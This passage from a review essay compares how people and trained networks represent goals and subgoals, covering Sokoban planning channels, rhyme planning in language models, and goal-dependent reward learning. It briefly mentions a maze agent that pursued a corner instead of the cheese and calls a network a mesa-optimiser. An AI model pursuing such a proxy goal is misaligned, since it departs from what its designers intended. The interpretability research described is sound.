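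The planning-effort model predicted people's subgoals better than the other theories of what subgoals are for, but the simple betweenness measure predicted them better still. Correa and colleagues suggest that people use something like betweenness as a shortcut to plans that take little effort to compute. The evidence comes mostly from people's own reports of their subgoals. When a trip had several equally short routes, people took one that passed through their stated subgoal 75% of the time, compared with 70.5% if they had picked among those routes at random. The instructions also suggested that setting subgoals might help, so the study is better evidence of which subgoals people choose than of how often they use them.

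Betweenness is laborious to calculate, since it depends on the shortest routes between all pairs of places, but people may not need to calculate it. Li and McClelland (2025), in *Learning to Decompose*, trained small neural networks to produce shortest routes on the same 30 maps. When several routes were equally short, the networks slightly favoured those through places with high betweenness, including on trips they had never practised. Networks that learned from random walks showed no such preference. Practice at taking short routes can therefore produce a human-like preference for bottlenecks without the learner calculating which places are bottlenecks.

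### Subtasks without goals

Researchers disagree about whether orderly subtasks require any representation of goals. In 2000 Richard Cooper and Tim Shallice built a model of coffee making with a unit for each action, more units for subtasks such as adding sugar, and *goal nodes* that controlled how activity passed between levels. Botvinick and Plaut objected that such models usually have the hierarchy built in and do not explain how anyone learns it. The models also work poorly when a subtask varies with its context. For example, a waiter might have three regular customers, who take no sugar, one spoonful and two. A model with a single unit for adding sugar cannot adjust the amount, while a model with a separate unit for each customer leaves out nearly everything the versions have in common. *We do as we construe* raises a similar problem about order, since some people add milk before sugar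 and others after.

Botvinick and Plaut instead trained a recurrent network. At each step, it received as input the object it was looking at and the object it was holding, and it output the next action. That action changed a simulated kitchen, which supplied the next input. The network learned to predict each step in four ways of making coffee and two of making tea, along with single actions that made sense in various situations. In some runs, an input unit for "coffee" or "tea" was active, but only on the first step. After that, the network had to track its progress through the activity of its hidden units, none of which the designers had assigned to a goal or subtask.

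The network learned all the sequences. When the researchers added random noise to the activity it carried from step to step, it made mistakes resembling everyday slips. With more noise, its mistakes resembled those of patients with *action disorganisation syndrome*, who have trouble with everyday tasks after brain damage. Noise should be especially harmful after a stir, when whether sugar or cream comes next depends only on the network's record of what it has done. Cooper, Ruh and Mareschal point out in *The Goal Circuit Model* that people's slips also tend to come at the transitions between subtasks.

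In *Hierarchical schemas and goals in the control of sequential behavior*, Cooper and Shallice (2006) replied that schemas and goals must be real causes of behaviour. They argued from new simulations that the network could not properly account for people's flexibility or their errors. For example, a person who wants sweet coffee can look for a sugar packet if the sugar bowl is empty. A system that represents the subgoal of sweetening the coffee can swap one method for another, whereas a network that has learned whole sequences may have to learn the new combination.

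In *Such Stuff as Habits Are Made On* (2006), Botvinick and Plaut answered that Cooper and Shallice had mistaken implementation details of this particular network for flaws in the theory, and had underestimated what recurrent networks in general can compute. Later evidence favours Botvinick and Plaut on the errors. *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks* reports that Cooper and Shallice's own reconstruction of the network reproduced its four main error results. Cooper and Shallice have the better case on flexibility. *A Computational Model of Routine Procedural Memory* describes two experiments in which people readily adapted a routine to new circumstances, and their choices depended on more than which steps usually went together.

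Botvinick and Plaut showed that a network can carry out nested subtasks, and make human-like mistakes, without a unit for any goal. Cooper and Shallice gave good reasons to doubt that a network trained only on fixed routines explains how people depart from them. But even if people need goals for this, a pattern of activity across many units, rather than a single dedicated unit, could represent a goal such as "the coffee should be sweet" and cause the same flexible behaviour. Despite his earlier view of routines, Botvinick went on to look for subgoals elsewhere, helping to run the delivery experiment, in which players had to adjust to a package that moved.

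### What to look for in a trained agent

If artificial agents choose subgoals as people do, their internal activity should mark the bottlenecks on a route before they reach them. Li and McClelland's networks offer little support for this so far. Probes could read the final goal from the networks' activity throughout the route, but found only limited information about the next few places. The probes did not cover places further ahead, so they could have missed a distant subgoal. Li and McClelland also trained networks that could fill in a route in any order. These networks gave more confident predictions that places with high betweenness would appear somewhere on the route, but did not fill those places in first, which someone planning around a bottleneck might do. A preference for routes through bottlenecks is therefore weak evidence of subgoals.

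Hierarchical reinforcement learning also predicts a change when the agent completes a subgoal, because one option ends and another takes over. It predicts an error signal only if progress towards the subgoal was surprising. The delivery task would be easy to adapt to test this. Suppose the mouse in the bottom left corner of the five-by-five grid needs a key to reach the cheese in the top right. Wherever the key is, the shortest route that collects it and ends at the cheese takes eight steps. Researchers could move the key from four steps away to seven, and compare the network's response with its response when the key moves to another square four steps away. The response would have to follow the distance to the key in many different layouts, since any network that can see the key will react when it moves. Finding no such response would prove little, because in ordinary reinforcement learning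 the training algorithm calculates prediction errors outside the network, which may have no reason to calculate them again.

The third possibility, raised by Botvinick and Plaut's network, is that an agent behaves hierarchically without any unit that represents a goal. Searching for one unit per subgoal could then miss a subgoal represented by a pattern across many units. Researchers could learn more by changing the agent's circumstances. Suppose a robot has learned to make coffee by copying people, and it sees someone put the sugar in. A robot with the subgoal of sweet coffee should skip that step, as long as it understands what it saw, while one that has learned only the sequence should add sugar again. If the robot skips the step, researchers could patch in activity from a run where nobody had added sugar and see whether it goes back to add it. Even if it does, they might have changed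 only its belief about the coffee. Researchers have found plans inside networks that play the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, but nobody appears to have tried the moving-key or the sugar test on a trained agent.

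## Plans and subgoals found inside trained networks

Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto target squares in a warehouse. The player cannot pull boxes, so one careless push, such as into a corner, can make the puzzle unsolvable. In 2019 Guez and colleagues trained a recurrent network that played Sokoban very well without a built-in simulator of the game or a procedure for searching through moves. Networks of this type also solve more puzzles when they have to wait before the first move, possibly because they use the time to compute a plan.

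Such a network might be planning, or it might have learned many good rules of thumb. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked inside one to find out. This was easier than usual because each of the network's three layers is a grid that matches the 8-by-8 board, with 32 numbers for every square, one for each *channel*. The network updates all its layers three times before each move, in steps called *ticks*, and carries its activity over to the next move.

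### Reading the plan

Bush and colleagues guessed that the network would plan square by square. For each square, they asked from which direction the player would next step onto it, and in which direction the player would next push a box off it. Each question has five possible answers, the four directions and "never". The team recorded 3,000 games and trained probes to predict the answers from the network's activity at each square. As a control, they trained the same kind of probe on the board itself, to measure how well it could predict the answers without the network's activity.

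The table gives F1 scores for the second layer, averaged over the five answers. Misses and false alarms both lower an F1 score. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always answers "never" scores just under 0.2.

| What the probe could see | Player's next step onto the square | Next push of a box off the square |
|---|---|---|
| Network activity at the square | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| The board at the square | 0.23 | 0.25 |
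| Network activity, 3 × 3 squares | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| The board, 3 × 3 squares | 0.46 | 0.52 |

The one-square control is weak because one square of the board contains little information about the future. The 3 × 3 control is fairer, and the network's activity is still far more informative.

Bush and colleagues also tested whether the network stores a timed list of moves, such as "left in three steps' time". Probes for such a list did only a little better than the control. The plan is therefore more like a set of directions tied to places on the warehouse floor than a list of moves in order.

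### Watching it form and changing it

When the researchers made the player stand still for five steps, which gave the network 15 extra ticks, the arrows became steadily better at predicting what the player later did. On one board, the network first planned to push a box down a short corridor, where the box would have cut the player off from another box. Within a few ticks, the network switched to a longer route that worked. It also formed sensible plans on boards with extra boxes or no player. During training, the network began to benefit from waiting at about the same time as the arrows became readable.

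To test whether the arrows control behaviour, the team built puzzles with a short route and a long one. Without edits, the network took the short route. They then used what the probes had learned to write "never" onto squares of the short route and an arrow onto the start of the long one. They counted an edit as successful if the network solved the puzzle by the long route. For comparison, they made edits of a similar size using untrained, random probes.

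| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player's route, trained probes | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Player's route, random probes | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, trained probes | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random probes | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Random edits succeeded surprisingly often, probably because any disturbance that puts the network off the short route leaves only the long one. Their success also varied greatly between probes. The first-layer result for boxes is therefore rather weak, but the others are convincing. In every successful run, the player still got all the boxes onto targets, so the edits changed the plan but not the goal.

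### The machinery behind the arrows

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, read the plan without probes. They inspected all 96 channels of a similar network by hand and found 59 *path channels*, which store future moves. In a "box down" channel, for example, a high value on a square means a box on that square will get pushed down.

The path channels also gave better control than probes. When the team tried to make the player take a different action from the one the network had chosen, editing the box channels worked 86% of the time, compared with 83% for probes, and editing the player channels worked 53% of the time, compared with 21%. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the probes had also picked up channels that merely correlate with the plan.

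The network builds its plan with *kernels*, small grids of weights that it applies at every square to combine the activity there with that of neighbouring squares. Some kernels start a route at a box or a target. Others extend it by one square, forwards from the box or backwards from the target. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, and the same kernels prune the route by spreading these values back along it. A last group makes competing directions on the same square suppress each other until one wins.

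### One board, step by step

A made-up board with a player (P), one box (B), one target (T) and one inner wall (#) shows how these parts work together:

```
    1  2  3  4
a   .  P  .  .
b   .  B  .  .
c   .  .  .  #
d   .  .  .  T
```

1. Start: the network activates both "down" and "right" at b2, where the box is. It also activates "right" at d3, because a push to the right from there would put a box on the target. A push down from c4 would do the same, but c4 is a wall and gets a negative value.
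2. Extend: from the box, "down" spreads to c2 and "right" spreads to b3. From the target, "right" spreads backwards to d2.
3. Connect: a box pushed down from c2 lands on d2, where "right" is already active, so the two halves of the route join up.
4. Prune: the other route runs through b3 to b4 and then down into the wall. The negative value spreads back from the wall through b4 and b3 and weakens "right" at b2.
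5. Choose: "down" is now stronger than "right" at b2 and suppresses it.
6. Act: the player channels copy the box's route, shifted by one square, since the player has to stand above a box to push it down. Further channels pick out the next move, and the player steps down from a2.

The finished plan for the box looks like this:

```
    1  2  3  4
a   .  P  .  .
b   .  ↓  .  .
c   .  ↓  .  #
d   .  →  →  T
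```

In the real network these steps overlap, and as the player moves, the network erases the arrows it has used.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested the less obvious steps by disrupting them. When they cut the connections between the "down" and "right" channels on a board with two equally good routes, both routes stayed active. When they made the negative values at a wall positive, the network planned a route through the wall. In a larger test on 512 puzzles, the same change stopped the pruning in 85% of cases in channels for distant moves, but in only 49% of cases in channels for the next few moves, where negative values also have other uses. Four other networks, trained separately, also developed path channels and extension kernels, and most showed the same competition between directions.

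### Search over moves, without a clear hierarchy

The path channels hold single pushes and steps, not a hierarchy of subgoals. The researchers found no channel that represents something like "clear the doorway", or anything like an option, with its own start and stopping conditions. Separate channels hold moves more than about ten steps away, but they divide the plan by time rather than by level. They let the network store one direction for the first box that will cross a square and a different direction for the second.

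The closest thing to a subgoal in the network is the relation between the box's route and the player's. After two pushes down on the board above, the player is on c2 and has to walk round through c1 to d1 before pushing right. Most people would call reaching d1 a subgoal. The network's player channels find a path to the place where the next push begins, so the player's plan serves the box's. But this division between box and player is fixed in the weights and is the same for every puzzle, whereas people divide different tasks in different ways.

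The unexplained parts of the network could still contain a hierarchy. Taufeeque and colleagues don't know what determines when the network switches from one box to another, which is where a subgoal such as "this box first" would be useful. They also could not interpret 21 of the channels.

Subgoals may be less useful to the network than to people. In Correa and colleagues' account, a subgoal replaces one long search with two short ones. Searching from both ends does the same, but without a halfway point chosen in advance. The network also extends all its routes at once, so extra branches add little work, while the planners in Correa's models check places one at a time, and each check adds work.

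### A stored plan for a goal on the board

The network stores its plan but gets much of its goal from the board. To show that it relies on the stored plan, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the path channels carried over from one step to the next, while still giving the network the current board as input. It solved 58% fewer puzzles. The drop was 11% when they erased the 37 other channels instead, and 41% when they erased 37 path channels chosen at random.

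The network, by contrast, receives the positions of the targets as input at every step. Training added weights that start a route wherever the board shows a target. Chalmers expected dormant goals to lie in a network's connections, and this goal is partly there. A probe that found the targets in the network's activity would mostly be detecting its representation of the board, and changing that representation would change a belief rather than a goal.

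Training penalised every step, and the network usually takes short routes, but this apparent goal has no representation of its own. The path channels do not record how long a route is. The network normally chooses the shorter route because that route's two ends meet first. Taufeeque and colleagues partly filled in two routes, of 13 and 7 squares, leaving two squares to fill in on each. The network chose the longer one. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter.

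Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a *mesa-optimiser*, a system that has learned to pursue goals through its own reasoning. The evidence for the reasoning is very good. But the goal is so closely tied to how routes start and spread that it would be hard to identify a separate part of the network that represents it, and Wentworth's retargeting plan needs such a part.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

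Language models produce text one *token*, or piece of a word, at a time, and they too might improvise, but in 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described a case where one planned a rhyme in advance. Researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The model's activity already represented "rabbit" at the line break, before it wrote the second line. When the researchers suppressed that representation, the model ended the line with "a powerful habit" instead, and the words leading up to the rhyme also changed.

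*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) argues that a plan must involve both forward and backward planning. In *forward planning*, a representation of a later word causes the model to write that word. In *backward planning*, the representation also shapes the preceding words so that they lead to the later one. A model that reads "The capital of Texas" may represent "Austin" early and need that representation to write "Austin" later. But it would write "is" next whatever the capital was, so this is no evidence of backward planning.

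The simplest test requires a model to plan only one word ahead. After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should write "an" only if it plans to write "accountant" next. Of five Qwen-3 models, only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, did this reliably. The two smallest always wrote "a". In the largest model, representations of "accountant" helped to produce "an", and suppressing them made "an" less likely. Amplifying these representations in the middle-sized models corrected many of their errors, and these models seem to have the beginnings of the same mechanism.

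When writing couplets, the same models planned much less. They wrote most of the second line without preparing for the rhyme, and drew on the first line for the rhyme sound only near the end. Hanna and Ameisen could steer the larger models towards a new rhyme about 40% of the time, but the words before it did not make that rhyme any more likely. People may similarly retrieve their goals when they need them.

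Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, concluded more generously that planning for a rhyme is universal, after testing 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged a model's activity over many lines with one rhyme, subtracted the average for another rhyme, and added the difference at the end of a new first line. One model had followed a line about a bird's wing with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When pushed towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The team then deleted the first line and the final word and had the model fill in the ending. All the models restored the rhyme more often than chance, so the words before the ending already made that rhyme more likely.

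### When there seems to be no plan

Much of the disagreement depends on where researchers intervene. In every model they tested, Maar and colleagues could change the rhyme by altering activity at the last word of the first line. But this may only change which word the model represents there. If the model represents "wing" as a word ending in "-ight", it will rhyme with "-ight" whether it plans the rhyme in advance or looks back at the first line only when it needs the rhyme.

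The line break is a better place to look, because it has no sound of its own. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested it in three families of models, with up to 70 billion parameters. Probes could read the coming rhyme there, and more easily in larger models. Ma and Rui then replaced the activity at the line break with activity from a line with a different rhyme. Only Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme, in up to 63% of attempts. They used only five pairs of prompts, so the true figure could be from 48% to 78%. The other models carried the information at the line break but hardly used it, and still relied on the rhyming word. Maar and colleagues likewise found a strong effect at the line break only in Gemma-3-27B and one other model.

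Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the carrot line to a much smaller model, Gemma-2-2B. It answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", but its representation of "habit" didn't affect the output until the last word. The model did sometimes plan when writing code. In one task it had to sort a list by the second item in each entry, which Python calls item 1 because it counts from zero. When the model chose an earlier comma, it was already preparing to write that "1". When the researchers suppressed this preparation, the model closed the bracket instead and got the task wrong. It switched between planning and improvising on similar tasks, and even from one token to the next.

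Other evidence suggests that these plans rarely extend far ahead. According to *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026), probes on models reasoning in writing usually had the next two tokens among their top five predictions. The probes could predict further ahead only on tasks with a regular pattern, and they found no precise overall plan at the start. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) also reports that signs of planning fade quickly with distance, but grow stronger as a model accumulates text of its own to follow. The models in these experiments are all small or old by the standards of late 2026, and most of the measures rise with model size, so failing to find plans in them is weak evidence about the strongest current systems.

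### Methods developed without cognitive science

Psychology contributed little to these studies. Bush and colleagues compared their definition of planning with one from neuroscience and found the two very similar, but their probes and edits came from research on neural networks. Taufeeque and colleagues described their network using terms from search algorithms. Maar and colleagues cited evidence that people plan words before saying them as a reason to expect something similar in language models, but they didn't draw their methods from it.

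Research on people could still help in designing experiments. Solway and colleagues' evidence suggests that people plan a trip from the bottleneck outwards. If Taufeeque and colleagues are right, the Sokoban network instead builds its routes inwards from the box and the target, so a doorway halfway between them should be one of the last squares to get an arrow. Researchers could check by reading the path channels tick by tick on boards with two rooms. If an arrow appeared at the doorway before either end of the route reached it, that would be the first good sign of a subgoal in this network.

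## How a goal changes what people value and notice

Training built a fixed goal into the Sokoban network's weights, whereas people can take on a new goal in seconds. If an experimenter tells them that a purple swirl is good and a green one bad, they start working for purple swirls. The previously meaningless picture now acts as a reward, and the new goal also affects what people notice and remember.

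### A meaningless picture as a reward

Studies of learning usually deal with two kinds of reward. Primary rewards, such as food and water, meet bodily needs. Secondary rewards, such as money and points, get their value from long association with primary ones. *Executive function assigns value to novel goal-congruent outcomes* (McDougle et al., 2022) describes a third kind. People learned from abstract pictures they had never seen before because the pictures matched their current goal, and this learning involved reward circuits deep in the brain. The paper attributes the pictures' value to executive function, the abilities people use to hold information in mind and control their attention.

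*Reward Function Compression Facilitates Goal-Dependent Reinforcement Learning* (Molinaro and Collins, 2025) measured the drawback of this flexibility. Participants learned by trial and error which of three keys went with each of six images, and saw each image 12 times. In some blocks, a correct press earned "+1" and a wrong one "+0". In others, every trial began with two abstract pictures labelled "Goal" and "Nongoal", and a correct press brought up the goal picture. Participants then pressed another key to "collect" a good outcome, which showed whether they had recognised it.

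In the experiment closest to McDougle's, the goal pictures changed on every trial. Participants chose correctly 67% of the time with pictures, twice as often as chance, and 80% of the time with points. By the end of a block, these figures were 82% and 93%. Participants learned less with pictures even though they mostly knew when they had succeeded. They got 95% of their collection responses right with pictures and 98% with points, and this small difference did not reliably predict who learned less. So the gap does not seem to come mainly from people failing to take in or recognise the goal picture, as McDougle's team had suggested they sometimes do.

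A neutral thing can also become rewarding more slowly, through repeated pairing with a reward. *On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2026) describes an experiment in which Parkinson and colleagues paired a signal with sugar water and then made rats dislike the sugar water. The rats still pressed a lever to get the signal. They wanted it for itself, since they no longer wanted the sugar water it had predicted. A goal picture gains its value immediately, but people may never want it for itself. Rigoli points out that someone who follows an experimenter's instructions may care only about feeling capable, avoiding boredom or impressing the experimenter.

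### From working memory to a simple rule

According to Molinaro and Collins, people first keep a new goal in *working memory*, the small amount of information they can hold in mind at once, and compare each outcome with it. This leaves less room for learning which key is correct. If the goals are consistent, people find a short rule that identifies them, such as "all the goal pictures are purple". They move the rule to long-term memory and then apply it without effort. Molinaro and Collins call such a rule a *compressed reward function*. Their six experiments varied how easy it was to find one:

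| Experiment | People | Goal pictures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54 | One, two, three or four pairs in a block | Accuracy fell as the number of pairs rose |
| 2 | 51 | Four goals and four nongoals, with or without a simple rule | Accuracy was higher with a simple rule |
| 3 | 90 | A new pair on every trial | 67% correct, against 80% with points |
| 4 | 93 | One pair for the whole experiment | 77% correct, against 80% with points |
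| 5 | 51 | A familiar pair on 25%, 50% or 75% of trials, otherwise a new one | 64%, 61% and 66% correct |
| 6 | 51 | A pair with fixed labels, or with labels swapped half the time | 62% correct with fixed labels, 55% with swapped ones |

Experiments 3 and 4 show the benefit of a constant goal. The disadvantage compared with points shrank from about 1.3 standard deviations (of the difference between a person's two scores) to about 0.4, and had almost disappeared by the end of a block. People also came to prefer the goal picture, rating it 0.05 higher than the other picture on a five-point scale before the task and 0.65 higher afterwards.

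Experiment 2 tests the idea of compression most directly. The outcomes were eight figures that differed in shape, colour and fill. In the easy blocks, one feature identified the goals. For example, every filled figure might be a goal. In the hard blocks, people needed all three features to tell whether a figure was a goal. The goals might be a filled orange cross, a filled green circle, an empty green cross and an empty orange circle. Both kinds of block had the same number of goals, shown equally often, but people learned better in the easy ones, by a little under half a standard deviation.

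So repetition alone cannot explain the improvement. But people may have improved without forming a rule. If every filled figure gains some value whenever one of them turns out to be a goal, a learner that generalises only by similarity will also find the easy blocks easier. Molinaro and Collins leave open whether people use rules, similarity or both. They attribute the lack of a clear effect in experiment 5 to the constant stream of new pictures overloading working memory. That is reasonable, but they had no separate measure of when a set of goals is too large to compress.

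Their mathematical model locates the problem in learning from the outcome, rather than in choosing a key. The learner stores a value Q for each key and updates it after every outcome r:

Q ← Q + α × (r − Q)

Each of the three keys starts with a value of 1/3. If the learning rate α is 0.6, one success raises the key's value to 0.73. If α is 0.3, the value rises only to 0.53. The model fitted the data well when it had a separate α for each kind of block. It fitted at least as well, with fewer adjustable numbers, when it calculated α from how quickly people collected their rewards. People who collected rewards more slowly in one kind of block than in another also tended to learn less in the slower kind. This links slow evaluation to slow learning, but the speed is an input to the model, which does not show anyone building a rule.

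A compressed goal can also be wrong. Someone who has reduced the goal to "purple" will welcome any purple picture, even one that was never a goal. Molinaro and Collins mention the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's idea of *value capture*, in which people gradually come to pursue a simple measure instead of the richer value it stood for. They have not yet tested whether compression causes such errors. The maze agent that went to the corner instead of the cheese made a similar mistake, although nobody has shown that compressing a goal caused it.

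### Reward as distance covered

Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?*, start from a different puzzle. A video game awards points, but nothing in nature does. The taste of an apple is a sensation like any other, and the animal has to work out that it is good. They propose that animals and people represent their current internal state, θ, and a desired state, θ*, and that reward is the progress from one towards the other:

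distance δ = ‖θ − θ*‖

reward = δ before − δ after

The idea comes from older theories of hunger and thirst. Suppose an animal is 3 units short of food and 4 units short of water. Its distance from the desired state is √(3² + 4²), or 5. Here is what various offers are worth to it:

| Offer | Food and water still missing | Distance left | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit of food | 3 − 1 = 2, and 4 | 4.47 | 0.53 |
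| One unit of water | 3, and 4 − 1 = 3 | 4.24 | 0.76 |
| Two units of food | 1 and 4 | 4.12 | 0.88 |
| One unit of each | 2 and 3 | 3.61 | 1.39 |

Water is worth more than food because the animal needs it more, and a mixture is worth more than a double helping of food. If the animal only drinks, each unit is worth less than the one before, even though the water is the same. The first four units are worth 0.76, 0.64, 0.44 and 0.16, and a fifth is worth −0.16 because it takes the animal past the desired state.

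This reward has the same form as the potential-based shaping that corrected the runner's training points, with the negative distance as the potential and γ = 1. An animal therefore can't collect extra reward by repeatedly getting thirsty and drinking.

Juechems and Summerfield think people also have desired states for things like money, health and professional status. Taxi drivers, for example, tend to go home once they have earned a certain amount, even on days with plenty of customers. In an experiment by Juechems and colleagues, people stocked a virtual zoo with lions and elephants and were paid according to the number of whichever animal they had fewer of. Their choices depended about equally on how many animals were on offer and on which kind they had fewer of. Activity in one region at the front of the brain tracked how much each choice evened out the numbers, regardless of the total.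 But because people were paid to keep the numbers even, the experiment shows only that the brain can track the distance to a desired state. It doesn't show that people naturally value things this way.

Some animal behaviour doesn't fit the distance theory. Animals go on eating after experimenters have put food directly into their stomachs, and Juechems and Summerfield accept that pleasure alone drives some behaviour. An experiment by Balleine, which Rigoli recounts, poses a different problem. Rats learned to press a lever for food while hungry. Later, when full, they pressed just as much as hungry rats as long as no food came, and stopped only after eating some. They had to learn that food is worth less on a full stomach. The theory can allow for this if animals must learn how each outcome changes their internal state, as Juechems and Summerfield suggest. Likewise, an artificial agent with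 a "fullness" input could fail a devaluation test just because it had never eaten while full.

### What people see when they want something

A goal also affects how people represent their situation. *A goal-centric outlook on learning* (Molinaro and Collins, 2023) compares two skiers on the same slope, one looking for friends and the other racing. The skiers attend to different things, consider different movements and count different outcomes as success. In one study the paper reviews, people in a brain scanner imagined using various objects either to anchor a boat or to start a fire. Activity in several regions of the cortex reflected how useful an object was for the current purpose more than which object it was.

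In a reply titled *Goal-free sensory encoding and learning*, Smit, Quek and colleagues object that the first stage of vision is largely the same whatever the viewer wants. In one experiment, people saw two overlapping striped patterns and had to report the angle of only one. At first, both angles could be read equally well from electrical activity recorded at the scalp. The relevant angle gained an advantage only about 230 milliseconds after the patterns appeared. In another experiment, people looked at things like plants and waves and either judged whether the things were alive, judged whether they could move, or just watched. The early brain responses were very similar in all three cases.

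The disagreement is mostly about timing. Brain scanners are too slow to separate the first 150 milliseconds of processing from what follows, and early visual areas receive signals back from later ones. Smit and colleagues accept that goals shape later processing and direct where people look. If trained networks are similar, giving an agent a different goal should change its later layers more than its first ones, and researchers who probe only the first layers could miss the goal.

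### Planning with less than the whole picture

People can also leave things out when they plan. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2022), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, proposed that people choose a simplified model of a task by weighing how useful it is against how complicated it is:

value of a model = U(plan made with the model) − C(model)

U is how well the plan works in the real task, and C is how much the model contains. Suppose the mouse's grid has three obstacles, and the value drops by 1 for each step and by 1 for each obstacle the mouse keeps in mind. With all three in mind, the mouse finds an eight-step route, for a value of −8 − 3 = −11. If only one obstacle is in the way, a model with just that one gives the same route and a value of −8 − 1 = −9. With an empty model, the mouse walks into the obstacle and needs 12 steps, for a value of −12. The best model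 contains only the obstacle in the way, and a different goal on the same grid might call for a different model.

Ho and colleagues had people find their way through mazes and then asked how aware they had been of each obstacle. People reported more awareness of the obstacles that were worth keeping in mind according to the formula. But to calculate the best model, a researcher has to solve the maze with many models, which takes more work than planning with the full maze. People must therefore have an easier way to decide what to ignore.

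Amir and colleagues, who gave the example of the walker telling apart routes that pass a café, do not assume a neutral description of the world to start from, whereas Ho's formula starts with a complete description of the maze and removes parts of it. They define a goal as a ranking of possible courses of experience, and a state as a set of experiences ranked equally. They take the idea from Dharmakīrti, a seventh-century Buddhist philosopher, who held that we call different objects cups because they all serve for drinking. In their account, learning means changing one's behaviour until the experiences it produces resemble the preferred set.

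Amir and colleagues predict that two ways of reaching the same goal, such as pressing a button with either hand, will produce different sensory and motor activity in the brain but more similar activity at later, more conceptual stages. They call their predictions about the brain speculative, but this one is compatible with what Smit and colleagues found about vision.

### Goals as models of how the world should be

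If goals are built from the same material as descriptions of the world, an agent could have one model of the world as it is and another of the world as it should be. In the LessWrong post *On Goal-Models* (February 2026), Richard Ngo suggests this and calls the second model a *goal-model*. Ngo contrasts it with a utility function, which gives every possible world a score. An architect who wants to build a great cathedral has a detailed sense of how its parts should fit together, but may not know how to score a cathedral that falls short, or which gamble between two flawed cathedrals to prefer. Such an architect's preferences violate completeness, the first condition that Bowling and colleagues require for a reward to capture a goal.

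An agent can steer by a goal-model, much as a rocket corrects its course without calculating how bad each possible miss would be. Ngo thinks this works best close to the goal. A school student who wants to run a large company is too far away to steer and must first choose between plans. Juechems and Summerfield use almost the same example, a student who wants to be a lawyer, but conclude that the student does act by reducing the distance to that goal. Ngo's view is more convincing, since it is hard to measure how far a student is from becoming a lawyer without already having a plan.

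Ngo calls the idea inchoate and admits not knowing what a world-model is. A comment on the post gives a working example, the *decision transformer*, which is a network trained to predict what happens in records of behaviour, such as recorded video games. Users tell it that the player eventually wins and have it predict the player's next move. It plays reasonably well without any utility function, but it does not reliably choose the move most likely to win, because it predicts what a winning player would do.

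### A goal code made of distances

Engineers have tried to represent an agent's goal using only the information the agent needs to reach it. *Dual Goal Representations* (Park, Mann and Levine, 2025) encodes a goal as a list of its distances, in steps, from every possible state. In a corridor of four squares, A, B, C and D, the goal of being on C becomes (2, 1, 0, 1). An agent on A can get closer to C by moving to B, which has a lower number.

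Park and colleagues proved that such lists contain enough information to reach the goal by the best route and leave out anything that does not affect how to get there. For example, if the agent receives its goal as a photograph, two photographs of square C taken in different light produce the same list. A complete list is impossible in large environments, so the researchers trained a network to estimate distances and used the network's internal representation of the goal instead.

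On 13 simulated tasks, such as walking through mazes and moving cubes with a robot arm, agents with this code scored 41 out of 100 on average, compared with 34 for agents given the goal in its original form. With camera images, the new code matched or beat every alternative on five of seven tasks but scored zero on two puzzles, where agents that saw the original goal image scored 22 and 65. Park and colleagues suspect that those agents benefited from processing the goal image together with the current view from the start, which a separate goal code doesn't allow.

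The researchers designed this code, so its success doesn't show that agents develop one like it on their own. But it does suggest specific tests. If an agent stores its goal as distances, patching in the code for another square should send it there by the shortest route from anywhere, and changing the lighting in the goal photograph should leave the code unchanged. An agent that simplifies the world as people do should also stop representing obstacles that don't matter for its current goal. A good test of this would be to change the goal but not the grid, and see whether the coarse map that Arghal and colleagues decoded from a language model changes.

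### Reward-like signals in language models

Researchers have looked harder for signs of reward. Several language models seem to contain something like prediction errors, although a trained network has no obvious need to calculate them. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (2024) describes patterns of activity in Llama 3 70B that resembled prediction errors and the values of actions. These patterns appeared while the model learned from rewards listed in its prompt, and editing them changed its behaviour in predictable ways.

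Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, studied models solving mathematics problems, with a correct final answer as the reward. They found that less than 1% of the units in a layer were enough to predict whether the model would succeed, and called these *value neurons*. To find *dopamine neurons*, they had the model finish its answer many times from the end of each paragraph to estimate its chance of success at that point. The change in this chance from one paragraph to the next is a prediction error. The activity of one dopamine neuron peaked when the model found a key step and dipped when it made a mistake.

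When Xu and colleagues silenced the top 1% of value neurons in a single layer, accuracy on the mathematics test fell from 75% to 20%, averaged over four layers. Silencing random units had almost no effect. In the one layer where they compared tasks, silencing value neurons barely affected the model's recall of facts. They call this evidence preliminary, partly because the chosen units may be ones with unusually strong activity. The value neurons' predictions were also only modestly accurate. Before the model had written anything, they scored 0.67 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while the length of the question alone scored 0.62. The neurons may partly reflect how hard the problem looks.

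Other studies have found a broader signal of how well things are going. *The Value Axis* (Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey, 2026) identified a direction in the activity of Qwen3-8B that separates confident answers from unconfident ones and correct code from corrupted code. Pushing activity towards the high end made the model correct itself less.

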